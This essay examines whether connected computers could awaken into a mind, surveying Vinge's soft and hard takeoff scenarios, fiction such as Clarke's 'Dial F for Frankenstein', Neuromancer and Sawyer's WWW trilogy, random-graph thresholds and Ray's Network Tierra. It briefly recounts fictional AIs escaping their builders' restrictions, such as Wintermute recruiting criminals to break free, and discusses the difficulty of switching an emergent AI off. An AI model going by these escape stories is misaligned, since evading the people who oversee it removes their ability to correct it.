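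- **Evolution:** engineers try many slightly different control programs in different buildings, keep those that waste the least fuel, and vary them again.
- **Embryology:** every valve gets the same short program and takes on a role that depends on its position and neighbours, much as cells with the same genes become skin or liver.
- **Training:** engineers give a program records of past weather and heating demand, and a learning rule adjusts it whenever its prediction is wrong.
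- **Sociology:** each building has a program with its own goal, and the programs bargain over a limited supply of heat.

An embedded network would suit evolution in one respect, because it could test many programs at once. If each trial takes a day, testing 100 versions of a program takes 100 days in one building but only one day in 100 buildings. However, evolution and training both need a score, and fuel saved is a narrow one. Using it would produce excellent heating but put little pressure on the programs to improve at chemistry or diplomacy. Embryology offers a way to organise parts but doesn't specify what they are for. Sociology brings back the problem of the Internet's users, who can exchange information freely and still want different things.

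Training embedded processors on a broader task might give them a wider range of abilities. Large language models, for example, learn largely by predicting text, and they have picked up many abilities that nobody specified in advance. Vinge suggested no comparable task for the digital Gaia.

The software Vinge had in mind would also have been a poor match for the hardware. He expected it to waste computing resources on a scale that would make the most extravagant programmers of 2005 "look like Scrooge", but embedded processors are mostly small and often short of power. He asked whether anyone should trust life-critical applications to such software and left the question open, though it is pressing for a network that includes brakes and pacemakers.

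### Soft and hard takeoff

Vinge thought the Singularity might arrive through either a soft or a hard takeoff. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which he thought would resemble a natural disaster more than a social change.

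Vinge gave his USENIX audience the network of small devices as his example of a soft takeoff. He thought it might even leave "time to create good feeling with the new entities". He did not say why this path would be slow, but the most likely reason is that people have to manufacture and install all those objects. Boilers, cars and door locks last many years, and most owners replace them only when they wear out.

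That reasoning applies to the hardware, but new software can quickly reach chips that are already in place. Vinge knew this. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes from the 2008 essay, he based the possibility of a hard takeoff partly on the Slammer worm, a self-copying program that spread across the Internet within minutes in 2003, and partly on his old comparison with the rise of humankind.

People could therefore spend twenty years installing a digital Gaia that then wakes up in an afternoon. This would reconcile the slow transition Vinge described in 2005 with the sudden awakening he described in 1993. It would also make a soft takeoff much less reassuring, because people would spend those twenty years getting used to convenient windows and radiators and would not yet have anything superhuman to befriend.

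## How has fiction explained the awakening of a network?

Vinge did not explain how a network begins to think. A novelist who wants the network as a character has to explain it, and writers have used five main mechanisms. In some stories, the network grows past a certain size, an accident sets it off, or somebody designs a mind that then takes it over. In others, a mind develops through selection, as people or machines keep whatever performs best and discard the rest, or the network learns from contact with a human mind. Many stories use more than one of these mechanisms.

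### Clarke's telephone network

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction cites Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), in which people link all the computers in the universe, as a classic case of a mind emerging from sheer complexity. Brown offered no mechanism beyond the linking, but Arthur C. Clarke did in "Dial F for Frankenstein".

Clarke's story opens early on 1 December 1975, when every telephone in the world rings at the same moment. People who answer hear a rushing noise and then the dialling tone. The day before, engineers had joined the world's telephone systems by satellite. A mathematician discussing the event with telephone engineers over a meal has a theory. An automatic telephone exchange is a mass of connected switches, like a brain with its neurons. No national network had enough switches to think, but the combined network did.

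The ringing is the first sign that the network in Clarke's story has woken, and strange faults follow. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* quotes the journalist John Markoff, who compared the network to a newborn baby that causes global chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. Like a baby that kicks and grabs before it has any plans, the network can do enormous damage without meaning harm. By the time the engineers understand what is happening, they can do nothing about it.

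In Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein," a mathematician argues that a telephone network with as many switches as a brain will think, as a brain does. But the number of switches isn't enough. A brain's thinking depends on which neurons connect to which, and on how those connections change with experience, while the switches in a telephone exchange only connect callers and then disconnect them. Real networks now have far more switches than Clarke could have had in mind.

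Reference works give different publication dates for the story. History of Information gives 1961. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives January 1965 in its entry on AI and January 1964 in its entry on computers, and both entries name *Playboy* as the magazine. The book database Worlds Without End also gives 1965, which is probably right. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, has credited the story as an inspiration.

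### Heinlein's joker

Robert Heinlein used the same mechanism at almost the same time in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, which a magazine serialised from December 1965. A single large computer runs the services of a colony on the Moon. Its owners keep adding memory and processing units for new tasks, and one day it wakes up. Manny, the repairman who tells the story, compares the number of its components with the number of neurons in a human brain. When the novel opens, he is already friends with the computer, which he calls Mike. The colony's authorities suspect nothing, and they call Manny in for a repair when Mike issues a janitor an absurdly large pay cheque as a joke.

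Heinlein added two things that Clarke did not have. First, Mike wants to understand humour, so he prints out a hundred jokes, and his human friends mark each one as funny, not funny or funny only once. Second, Heinlein saw that a threshold ought to work in both directions. After an attack damages the computer, it still does its routine work but Mike no longer answers, and Manny wonders whether it has dropped below the critical number. He never gets to test this, and he admits that the number was only a hypothesis.

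### Alfvén's long history

*The Tale of the Big Computer*, which the physicist Hannes Alfvén (1966) wrote under the name Olof Johannesson, tells the history of computers from a distant future. It came out in Swedish in 1966 and in English two years later. The story has no moment of awakening. People hand over more and more of their society to data-processing machines until society stops functioning. After the disaster comes a "Symbiotic Age", in which computers take over the maintenance of other computers, and eventually that age ends too.

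The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places Alfvén's book among stories that treat machine intelligence as the end product of evolution on Earth. The machines evolve through selection, at first by human customers, who keep each improvement because it is useful and come to depend on it. Nobody discovers the result because it doesn't arrive on a particular day. Vinge expected embedded processors to spread in much the same way, one money-saving chip at a time. But when he matched stories to his paths in 2005, he listed Alfvén's book under successful AI research rather than under either network path.

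### Minds that somebody built

In Vinge's own *True Names* (1981), the mind on the network arises partly by design and partly by accident. The hero and his fellow hackers, who meet in a shared virtual world, try to identify a newcomer called the Mailman, who communicates only by text and takes a long time to reply. The Mailman turns out to be a program from an abandoned American government security project. A copy had been running unnoticed and growing by taking over more of the network's computers. The slow replies are the clue to its identity, because it can imitate a person but not fast enough for live conversation.

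The awakening in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) is less accidental. A family company, Tessier-Ashpool, has two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer. Built-in restrictions and a special police force are supposed to keep AIs from becoming more powerful, so Wintermute recruits a group of criminals to help it break free and merge with Neuromancer. The merged mind then tells Case, a hacker in the group, that it has become the whole of the "matrix", Gibson's worldwide data network. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that in the sequel, *Count Zero* (1986), AIs appear on the network as the gods of Voodoo.

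Gibson's network never wakes up by itself. A mind that already exists moves in, much as in Vinge's 1993 aside about embedded systems.

### Minds with people inside them

In Vinge's Internet Scenario, the users are part of the mind that awakens, but most fictional networks wake up without them. Michael Swanwick included them in *Vacuum Flowers* (1987), which Vinge cited in 1993 as an example of how frightening the prospect could be. In the novel, the people of Earth have become parts of the Comprise, a single mind that runs across their linked brains, and everyone elsewhere in the solar system fears it.

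Swanwick's Comprise can spread only so far, because its parts drift away from the whole if they can't exchange signals quickly. A radio signal could reach the far side of the Earth in about 70 milliseconds, but it needs 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and at least three minutes to reach Mars. This idea about size is better founded than Clarke's and has the opposite implication, since adding parts beyond a certain distance makes a single mind harder to sustain.

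Bruce Sterling imagined a much gentler arrangement in "Maneki Neko" (1998). People in Japan carry pocket computers that suggest small favours for strangers, such as buying an extra coffee and handing it to a man on a bench. In return, strangers do favours for them. When the network targets an American prosecutor, she suffers one petty misfortune after another, each caused by someone doing a small task, and comes to suspect a conspiracy. Sterling never settles whether the network has a mind or is just ordinary software that matches needs with people nearby.

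Vinge listed this story beside Stock's *Metaman*. It may be the best fictional version of his Internet Scenario, since people do the physical work and supply most of the judgement. It also avoids the problem of conflicting goals, because each person sees only one easy, pleasant request and nobody has to agree on a plan.

### Dust, and a rabbit

Karl Schroeder's *Ventus*, published around the turn of 2001, is the closest thing to a novel of the digital Gaia. Tiny machines fill the soil, air and water of a planet, and the intelligences that run them, which the inhabitants call the Winds, keep the planet fit for life. Human designers sent the machines ahead to prepare it for settlers. But the Winds did not accept the settlers as masters, and the settlers' descendants still cannot command them.

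In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) described the conflict in *Ventus* as one between "big iron" (large central computers) and computing that is everywhere. He also mentioned Schroeder's *The Sunless Countries*, in which people can ask the dust for an aircraft and the dust evolves one on the spot. This is very fast selection, but the person asking still supplies the goal. The planet's intelligence in *Ventus* has designers, too. Schroeder made the digital Gaia vivid but didn't show how one could arise from processors that manufacturers had installed for other reasons.

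Vinge returned to the subject in *Rainbows End* (2006), set in a California full of wearable computers and networked objects. Conspirators hire an online agent who appears as a cartoon rabbit and is far more capable than they expected. They suspect that Rabbit is an AI, but Vinge never confirms it, and no character learns what Rabbit consists of or how it began. Readers can therefore argue about Rabbit much as Vinge expected people to argue about a real Internet Scenario.

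### Sawyer's lost packets

Robert J. Sawyer worked out the most detailed mechanism, in the trilogy *Wake* (2009), *Watch* (2010) and *Wonder* (2011). *Finished with the WWW books* (Sawyer, 2011) reproduces the journal entry from January 2003 in which he recorded the idea. He immediately thought of Clarke's story, but could not find a book in which consciousness emerges on the web. He wanted a plausible route to that awakening. In *Wake in major computing publication* (Sawyer, 2009), he was proud that the magazine of a large computing society had printed a piece outlining some of his ideas.

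He started from a real feature of the Internet. Under the older of the two versions of the Internet Protocol now in use, each packet carries a "time to live", a number that every router lowers by one. When it reaches zero, the router throws the packet away, so lost packets don't circle for ever. The packet also carries a checksum, a number calculated from its other labels so that routers can detect errors. Since every router changes the time to live, it has to change the checksum too.

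In Sawyer's three books, according to the reader's account in Logos Con Carne's *Sawyer*, faulty software has corrupted the time to live in a growing number of packets, so they never expire. At each node the checksum changes and the packet flips between odd and even, like a bit switching between 0 and 1. Billions of these packets make up a cellular automaton that computes a mind, which later takes the name Webmind.

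A cellular automaton is a collection of cells, each in one of a few states. Time moves in steps. At every step each cell looks at its neighbours and applies a rule, the same for all of them, to work out its next state. Take a row of cells that are either on (#) or off (.), and let a cell be on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. A single "on" cell then develops like this:

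```
step 0   . . . # . . .
step 1   . . # . # . .
step 2   . # . . . # .
step 3   # . # . # . #
```

On a longer row, the same rule produces triangles inside triangles, although nothing in the rule specifies triangles. The best-known automaton, John Conway's Game of Life, uses a flat grid in which each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, travels across the grid indefinitely. Enthusiasts have combined gliders and other patterns into working computers, so an automaton can in principle run any program that a laptop can, given enough cells.

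This makes Sawyer's choice a clever one, but a cell's next state depends on its neighbours, whereas a packet's checksum depends only on that packet's own labels. Billions of packets that flip independently compute nothing together. They would also rarely flip. Lowering the time to live by one raises the checksum by 256, an even number, so an odd checksum stays odd except about once in every 256 routers, when the count wraps round. Even if the packets did affect one another, they would still need a starting pattern that amounted to a program for thinking, which Sawyer leaves to chance.

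### A girl, a mirror and a reading lesson

In Philosophy Now's interview *Robert J Sawyer*, Sawyer called the web's consciousness an emergent property of a complex "system of systems", which could also describe Clarke's telephones. But he did not think the automaton would be enough, and in his novels the mind becomes self-aware only after two further events.

In one event, the Chinese government cuts the country off from foreign networks to hide a massacre during an epidemic. This splits the dim new mind in two, and the halves merge when the government restores the links. The other event involves Caitlin Decter, a fifteen-year-old blind from birth because her retinas encode visual signals in a form her brain cannot use. A Japanese researcher gives her an implant that sends the signals over the Internet to his server, which corrects them and sends them back. The mind on the web also receives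 them.

As an unexpected side effect, one mode of the implant lets Caitlin see the structure of the web, with the automaton flickering in the background. The mind is watching through her eye, so it sees itself as if in a mirror. It then follows her reading lessons and learns its letters when she does. SFScope's *A reivew of Wake by Robert J. Sawyer* (2009) points out that readers follow this from inside the new mind, whereas Heinlein showed Mike only from outside.

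Caitlin and the adults around her use statistics to test the flicker. In ordinary English, the second most common word turns up about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this gives a straight line with a slope of −1. The flicker gives the same line, so they decide that it carries a message. Outside the novel this would be weak evidence, because random typing and the populations of cities produce nearly the same line. They get better evidence by measuring how complex the patterns in the flicker are. The result keeps rising as Caitlin's teaching goes on.

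According to Logos Con Carne, Sawyer reasons that sight makes such a difference because signals from a retina resemble the scene that causes them, unlike the abstract code of digital video, so the mind can understand them directly. This is doubtful, because an uncompressed digital picture also preserves which points lie next to which, and even Caitlin's brain, which evolved for sight, needs a lot of practice before the signals mean anything to her. Webmind would also need some way to improve with practice. Sawyer has it treat Caitlin's switch to the web-viewing mode as a reward for progress, but it could do that only if it already wanted something.

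Sawyer's human models for the awakening are more persuasive than his engineering. In a passage he quoted from *Wake*, Sawyer (2009) refers to "bicameralism", the speculative theory that ancient people heard their own thoughts as outside voices and became conscious in the modern sense when they recognised the voices as their own. Sawyer took the passage's phrase "soul dawn" from Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child and learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her hand. But Keller already had a brain that could learn, while a mass of stray packets would have to acquire that ability.

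### From numbers to teachers

| Story | Main mechanism | What the mind consists of | Source of its knowledge of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dial F for Frankenstein" | Size | Telephone switches | Nothing but the network's own traffic |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | Size | One much-extended computer | Stored data, then human friends |
| *The Tale of the Big Computer* | Selection | Society's computers | The work people give it |
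| *True Names* | Design and accident | A program on many computers | Its original programming and the network |
| *Neuromancer* | Design | Two merged AIs | Its builders and the network |
| *Vacuum Flowers* | Contact with human minds | Linked human brains | The people it contains |
| "Maneki Neko" | Left open | Pocket computers and their users | The users' needs and errands |
| *Ventus* | Design | Tiny machines throughout a planet | Sensors everywhere |
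| *Rainbows End* | Left open | Unknown | Unknown |
| WWW trilogy | Accident, then contact with a human mind | Stray packets | A girl's eye, then her lessons |

Clarke's network woke through size alone. Later authors mostly gave their networks something to perceive, a designer or a teacher. The trend is loose, since Mike had human teachers as early as 1966. But they taught him after he woke, whereas in Sawyer's trilogy human contact helps cause the awakening. Part of the reason may be that Sawyer's readers had used a network far larger than Clarke's for years, so size would no longer have been enough to convince them.

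### What the stories missed and what they anticipated

The minds in the awakening stories tend to acquire intelligence, wishes and apparently experience at about the same time, as Clarke's network, Mike and Webmind do, although these can come separately. Clarke, Heinlein and Sawyer also expected the mind to appear as a by-product of equipment that people had installed for something else. Gibson's guess was better on this point, because he had a family firm build its AIs deliberately, and the programs that now hold conversations came from companies that set out to make them.

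Sawyer came close to describing what large language models learn from. Once Webmind can read, it goes through all of Wikipedia, then the free library Project Gutenberg, then the rest of the text on the web. But Webmind is awake before it starts to read, while a language model gets most of its abilities from the text. In a poem from a 1998 version of Ray Bradbury's story *Night Call, Collect*, the words come first, as they do for language models. Telephone wires soak up the words that pass through them every night, and a "mindless beast" later rings somebody up and whispers them back, as "a miracle of bad advice".

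Heinlein's joke list was another good guess, because companies that train language models also ask people which of several answers they prefer and adjust the model to match. The Mailman's long-delayed letters look less prophetic now that programs answer in seconds, but Vinge was right that text alone could leave people unsure whether they were dealing with a person.

Several writers also asked how anyone could switch such a mind off. In *Watch*, an American agency has a standing plan to destroy any AI that emerges, or at least to make sure it has an off switch, but the Internet's designers deliberately built it without one. In *Rainbows End*, the conspirators cut Rabbit off by canceling the digital certificates that verify its identity, but many other people and businesses depend on the same issuer, and their systems fail too.

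## Why has connecting more computers not produced a mind?

Clarke's telephone network woke up because it had as many switches as a brain has neurons. The same reasoning, applied to the real Internet, runs as follows:

1. A brain is a network of simple parts, the neurons, and no neuron can think.
2. Minds therefore arise from the connections between neurons.
3. The Internet is also a network of simple parts, and it now has about as many of them as a brain.
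4. So the Internet should have a mind by now, or get one soon.

This threshold argument is better than it may look. Its first two premises are roughly right, and its third is close enough to true that something should have happened by now if the argument were sound.

### Counting the parts

Besides the brain's 100 billion neurons, Zorpette and Horgan cite roughly a quadrillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A later count put the number of neurons at about 86 billion. Estimates of the number of connected devices depend on what is included, but they now run to tens of billions. Five billion phones, each with 10 billion transistors (the tiny switches on a chip), would have 50,000 transistors for every synapse in a brain.

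| | One human brain | Connected machines |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 86 to 100 billion neurons | Tens of billions of devices |
| Smaller parts | About 10^15 synapses | About 5 × 10^19 transistors in phones |
| Direct links per unit | Thousands per neuron | Often one or two per device |

Connected computers have about as many units as a brain, far more parts within those units, and far fewer links between them. A laptop usually has one link, to the nearest router, and reaches everything else through that router.

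Processing speed supports the threshold argument no better. The 2008 report multiplied a quadrillion synapses by ten signals a second to estimate that the brain performs 10 quadrillion operations a second, and predicted that supercomputers would pass that figure within a decade. Japan's K computer did so in 2011, but it only ran the simulations scientists gave it. In the same report, the neurobiologist Steven Rose objected that the brain may also compute through genes and hormones, which could make the true figure many orders of magnitude higher. A higher figure would explain why the K computer did not become a mind, but it would also mean that today's counts are not evidence for the threshold argument.

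The argument goes wrong between the second premise and the conclusion. Suppose a surgeon could disconnect every neuron in someone's brain and reconnect each one at random to the same number of others. The brain would have as many neurons and connections as before, but the person's mind would be gone. Minds arise from particular connections, but the conclusion follows only if enough connections of any kind would produce one. Elephants are also a problem for the argument, because an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. The psychologist Steven Pinker said in the 2008 report that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

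### What a real threshold produces

Large networks do have thresholds. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked one out around 1960 for random graphs. In a random graph with a large number of nodes, n, each pair is linked with the same small probability, c/n, so a node has c links on average. While c is below 1, the nodes form many small clusters with no path between them. Once c exceeds 1, a single cluster, the giant connected component, contains a sizeable share of all the nodes.

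Call that share S. A node is outside the giant component only if it has no link to any node inside. There are Sn nodes inside, and the chance that a given one of them has no link to the outsider is 1 − c/n. The chance that all of them lack one is (1 − c/n)^(Sn), which for large n is almost exactly e^(−cS). This must equal the share of nodes outside, 1 − S, and so

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always solves the equation, and it is the only solution until c passes 1. For c = 2, a guess of 0.8 on the right-hand side gives 0.798 on the left. Putting 0.798 back in gives 0.797, and repeating the step hardly changes the result.

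| Average links per node (c) | Share of nodes in the giant component (S) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

In a graph of a million nodes, the largest cluster has a few dozen nodes at c = 0.5 and about 800,000 at c = 2. This is emergence in the proper sense, because the whole has a property that no single link has, which is that a message starting at one node can reach most of the others. The equation does not depend on what the nodes do, so it is the same for villages joined by roads or people who pass on a cold. A road network can cross this threshold without becoming a mind, so crossing it is not enough to produce one.

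Engineers attach each new device to the Internet on purpose, so it is not a random graph, and it passed this reachability threshold almost from the start. Someone could still propose a different threshold for thinking, but they would have to say which quantity must cross it and why thought should appear once it does.

### A network that leaves messages alone

The Internet's designers kept the middle of the network simple. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark set out the reasoning, known as the end-to-end principle, in the early 1980s. Suppose one hospital sends a scan to another. Every router on the way could check for errors, but a faulty disk at either end could still corrupt the file, so the receiving computer has to check it anyway. Most of the checking by routers therefore adds little. Jobs like this belong in the computers at the ends, and the network should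 mainly carry data unchanged.

A neuron receives signals through thousands of synapses, and whether it fires depends on all of them together, so what it sends on is a new signal. A router, by contrast, is meant to pass each message along without changing its content or combining it with others. Some network equipment does interfere with traffic. Firewalls discard suspicious packets, for example, and some devices rewrite addresses, but they do this to protect traffic or get it through.

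The network does adapt. Routers send their neighbours information about which destinations they can reach, and if a ship's anchor cuts a cable, they find other paths. Congestion control adjusts how fast computers send data. Under the classic method, a computer sends a little more with each round trip until packets go missing, usually because a router has run out of room to store them. It then halves the amount and starts increasing it again. Millions of computers doing this separately share a busy cable reasonably well without central direction.

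The Internet regulates its traffic without a planner, as in the Gaia hypothesis, and this regulation has the same limit. It improves only delivery, so even the best possible version would deliver every packet promptly but do nothing with the contents. The process also retains little information, because a computer discards most of its measurements of a route soon after the transfer ends.

### What brains have besides connections

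A brain changes as it learns, and so does an artificial neural network during training. In an artificial network, each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A simple learning rule for one weight is

new weight = old weight + rate × error × input

A junk-mail filter might give the word "prize" a weight of 0.2. If a message containing the word arrives (input 1) and the filter's junk score for it is 0.5 too low, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight to 0.25, so the next such message will get a slightly higher score. Training repeats this correction many times. Neuroscientists know less about the brain's rules, but synapses strengthen, weaken and dissolve with experience. Jeff Hawkins, who founded a company that models the human neocortex, said in the 2008 report that experience and training largely define intelligence. On the Internet, whether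 an email saves or ruins a company makes no difference to the cables and routers that carried it.

Natural selection also shaped brains. For more than half a billion years, animals whose nervous systems worked well left more offspring, so a baby starts with a brain that is already good at learning. Engineers use a similar but much faster process when they keep the neural network designs that score best. Network operators have also selected among Internet protocols, but for reliable packet delivery rather than for learning.

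The Internet's owners and users also have no single objective, and they don't survive or fail together. By contrast, when a neural network is trained, one score guides the changes to every weight. An animal's neurons share a body, so they all live or die by what it does.

The last difference is a closed loop of sensing and acting. A baby reaches for a cup, misses, sees how far off the reach was and tries again. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in the 2008 report that he had learned from his early robotic insects how important it is to couple AI to a body. A language model in training gets a more limited version of this loop, since each guess at the next word is checked against the actual text. The Internet as a whole makes no guesses that could be corrected.

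Some systems *on* the Internet do have all of this. To increase a company's revenue, a program that selects advertisements can record who clicks, adjust its weights and try again. But the company had to build that program, and the network only delivered the clicks to it.

### Network Tierra

In the 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray tried to supply some of the missing conditions. His earlier system, Tierra, ran inside one computer. Its "digital organisms" were short programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processor time. In *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray describes a few hundred organisms, each with under a hundred bytes of code, in about sixty thousand bytes of memory. They evolved in response to one another for a long time but always stopped producing anything new eventually.

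Ray thought a richer environment might help. He estimated that a single machine complex enough would cost 300 million dollars, according to an article from the California Academy of Sciences. He proposed instead a network that used spare capacity on thousands of volunteers' computers, and hoped it would produce a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion.

Network Tierra ran in the background on each computer and stopped whenever somebody touched the keyboard or mouse. The organisms therefore had plenty of processor time on some machines and none on others, and which machines were idle kept changing. They needed processor time to reproduce, so an organism that could find idle machines would leave more descendants. Ray's team also wiped out all the organisms on a machine from time to time, so that lineages that never travelled would die out.

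The team wrote the first organism by hand. In its mature form it had ten "cells", strands of one program running in parallel. Two cells handled reproduction, each copying half of the code. The other eight were sensory, and each collected data on a different machine. They then compared the machines in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, by how much processor speed there was for each organism already living there. The offspring went to the winning machine. Ray wanted the organisms to keep both types of cell under natural selection and then evolve more types.

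In tests on about 140 computers in Japan, the United States and Europe between November 1996 and January 1997, the digital organisms lost their sensory cells. Their descendants first worked down the list of machines, and later ones sent their offspring to random addresses. Sensing other machines used processor time that could have gone into copying, and the information evidently didn't make up for the lost time. More than a third of the speed readings the team collected in December were zero because someone was using the machine, and on many machines the changes in speed may have been too erratic to predict.

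A software bug caused part of the trouble. However large the network was, every organism received data only on roughly the first fifteen machines in the list. Ray's colleague Joseph Hart found the bug, and in a new run that began on 3 November 1997 the sensory cells survived. Blakeslee wrote in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* that this run used 150 computers around the world, though the team had started it on sixty machines at one Japanese institute. She reported three cases in which a gene (here a stretch of code) had been duplicated. The reproductive cells used one copy and the sensory cells used the other, and the copies had begun to diverge slightly. Biologists think that duplication followed by divergence was important in the evolution of complex animals.

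Accounts differ on whether he reached the second goal. Taylor (2014), in *Artificial Life and the Web*, calls the results mixed and concludes that the number of cell types never increased, citing a 1998 paper by Ray. In his own summary, Ray claims an increase from two to three, because the sensory cells had divided their work between two groups. He based this on tools his team had developed over the previous year, so he may have been describing results from after the 1998 paper. He also warned that deciding which differences between cells are meaningful takes a lot of human judgement. Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, report that the organisms evolved various ways to find processor time.

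The experiment added at most one cell type. It is weak evidence about what evolution could do on a much larger network, because Ray had the spare time of around 150 machines instead of the thousands he wanted. The machines' owners also could not have tolerated much more traffic from it. In a full-scale test in August 1997, Network Tierra accounted for as much as half of the traffic in and out of some sites.

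Ray's experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that connection is enough to produce a mind. He gave his organisms copying, variation, selection, senses and a way to move, none of which the Internet provides by itself, and for a year they became simpler. More computers gave them more room, but whether they kept their senses depended on whether sensing gave them an advantage. Ray similarly concluded that no amount of computing power is intelligent unless something organises it properly.

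Later work on artificial evolution did not quickly overcome the obstacle. Organisms in one run of the single-machine Tierra grew longer without growing more complex. Standish (2006), in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, still counted open-ended evolution in an artificial system among the field's open problems. Channon quotes the researchers Bedau, Snyder and Packard, who suspected that no artificial system yet had unbounded evolution but thought it might be detectable in the global economy or in Internet traffic. If it is, that is probably because people keep inventing new things to send.

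### What Google had noticed

Brooks wondered whether an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, might already exist unnoticed on Google's servers, which he thought were probably the largest computer network on the planet. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, he asked Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, whether the company had seen any unexpected emergent properties. Norvig said it had not, according to Brooks's account in Zorpette and Horgan's 2008 report.

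Reports from the conference itself are more complicated. In *Google co-evolving with the Web*, Farber (2007) reports that Norvig named two surprises. The first was that Google had changed the web by indexing it. Google had believed it was only copying the web, but site owners studied how it ranked pages and changed their sites to rise in the results. Google changed its methods in response, and the web changed again. The second was odd behaviour in how switches, the devices that join computers within a network, balanced bandwidth between them. *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), a blog post by someone who attended the talk, names Brooks as the questioner and gives the same answer about the web.

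The versions are consistent if Brooks was asking about something like a mind and Norvig's surprises seemed too ordinary to count. The surprises are ordinary, since the first is a contest between people carried on through software and the second concerns delivery. Still, they show that Google's engineers noticed some unplanned effects. Google's network was also a more likely place for a mind to emerge than the Internet at large, because it had one owner and many programs that learned. That nobody found a mind there is mild evidence against one elsewhere, though nobody seems to have looked for one.

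Norvig gave the same audience a list of what a general intelligence would need. According to Farber, it included a way to reason about uncertain facts, a way to build up from pixels to lines to faces, a way to learn over both, lots of data, continuous updating and efficiency. The Internet was already good at supplying data. Adding more computers would supply more data but do very little to provide the other items on the list.

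### The Age of Failed Dreams

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) suggested that if the Singularity never came, the reason might be that people never learned to "do the software" or, for the more mystically inclined, to "find the soul in the hardware". The mystical version is close to the threshold argument because it assumes that the hardware contains a soul.

In the scenario Vinge called the Age of Failed Dreams, the failure spreads from software to everything else. Programmers go on writing software much as before, and projects that try to use the new hardware fail too badly for any amount of money to hide. A bug in a fully automatic flight control system, for example, might bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at once, whereas human controllers occasionally let two collide. Customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use. Manufacturers slow down,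 and Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the transistors on a chip, ends before physics requires it to. People are left with superb entertainment and some very large databases, "but without software to properly exploit them". Vinge pictured elderly nerds in 2040 asking what had happened to the Singularity.

Vinge did not expect it, and in the same notes he still rated the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. But he had considered the possibility, and his logarithmic formula from 2005 described one way he thought "Murphy's Law trumps Moore's Law".

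The Age of Failed Dreams has been a poor forecast for computing in general. Demand for advanced chips has grown, and companies have found a way to exploit very large collections of text by training language models on them. It is a much better diagnosis of why the network scenarios did not happen. People spent decades successfully connecting the world's computers, but that work did not include writing software to make the network think, because tasks such as delivering email did not require it.

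### Would anyone recognise it?

Perhaps the mind is there and people cannot see it. A neuron cannot detect the person it belongs to, and the Internet's users may be in the same position. Vinge allowed for this, at least in the Internet Scenario. A speaker argued in a talk published by Edge that powerful intelligences with their own emergent goals already exist, citing corporations and nation states. He added that there might be another "lurking inside Google" that he could not perceive.

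The best reply to the arguments above is that we might not recognize the Internet's mind if it had one. A mind spread over billions of machines might have no interest in people and no use for language, and its thoughts might consist of patterns that engineers classify as normal traffic. The fact that nobody has met such a mind therefore doesn't prove that there isn't one.

If the cables and routers have no learning rule, no common objective and nothing to correct them, there is little reason to expect the Internet to have a mind, whether or not anyone could detect it. The argument that a mind might exist unnoticed applies equally well to the road network or the weather, and most people want more than the bare possibility before they believe that either has one.

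People can also investigate unexplained behaviour on a network. Ray's team once recorded organisms leaving a machine at roughly ten times the usual rate for about three hours. One theory was that mutants had evolved to live in the network itself, bouncing from machine to machine so fast that the program that removed old organisms never caught them. The team wrote such a bouncer, released 400 copies into a network of four machines, and watched the traffic return to normal in less than ten minutes. That made the theory unlikely but left the cause unknown. Somebody who suspected a mind in Internet traffic could likewise predict what it would do and check.

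The reply is strongest when the users count as part of the mind, as they do in Vinge's definition. The mind's achievements would look like human achievements, and people would take the credit for them, as they do inside companies and states. The reply is much weaker if the mind consists of machines alone. Vinge's standard was effectiveness, and a network far more effective than people should produce results that neither people nor ordinary software could have produced.

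## Could the Internet be conscious without anyone noticing?

A network could be conscious, as a dreamer is, without being effective enough to count as superhuman. A network may also be capable without experiencing anything. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, describe a feed-forward network, in which signals travel from one layer to the next and never come back. Over a limited number of steps, such a network can match the outputs of one with feedback, so a large enough one could in principle talk exactly like a person while, under their theory, feeling nothing.

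If they are right, nobody can tell whether the Internet is conscious just by watching what it does. The answer depends on which kinds of physical systems have experiences, and researchers disagree about that.

### A camera with a million sensors

Giulio Tononi first published his integrated information theory in 2004. It starts from experience and works back to the brain, an approach that owes much to Descartes, who could not doubt his own existence as a thinker, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*. Tononi begins with features he thinks every experience has. One is that it is specific, meaning that it differs from a vast number of others the person could have had. Another is that it is unified. Somebody who reads the word "honeymoon" does not have one experience of "honey" and a separate one of "moon".

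*Can Machines Be Conscious?* (Koch and Tononi, 2008) compares a person with a photodiode, a simple light sensor, facing a screen that turns on and off. Both can distinguish light from dark. The photodiode has only two states, so its dark state rules out only one alternative. A person who sees a dark screen also rules out a red screen, the Statue of Liberty and everything else they might have seen.

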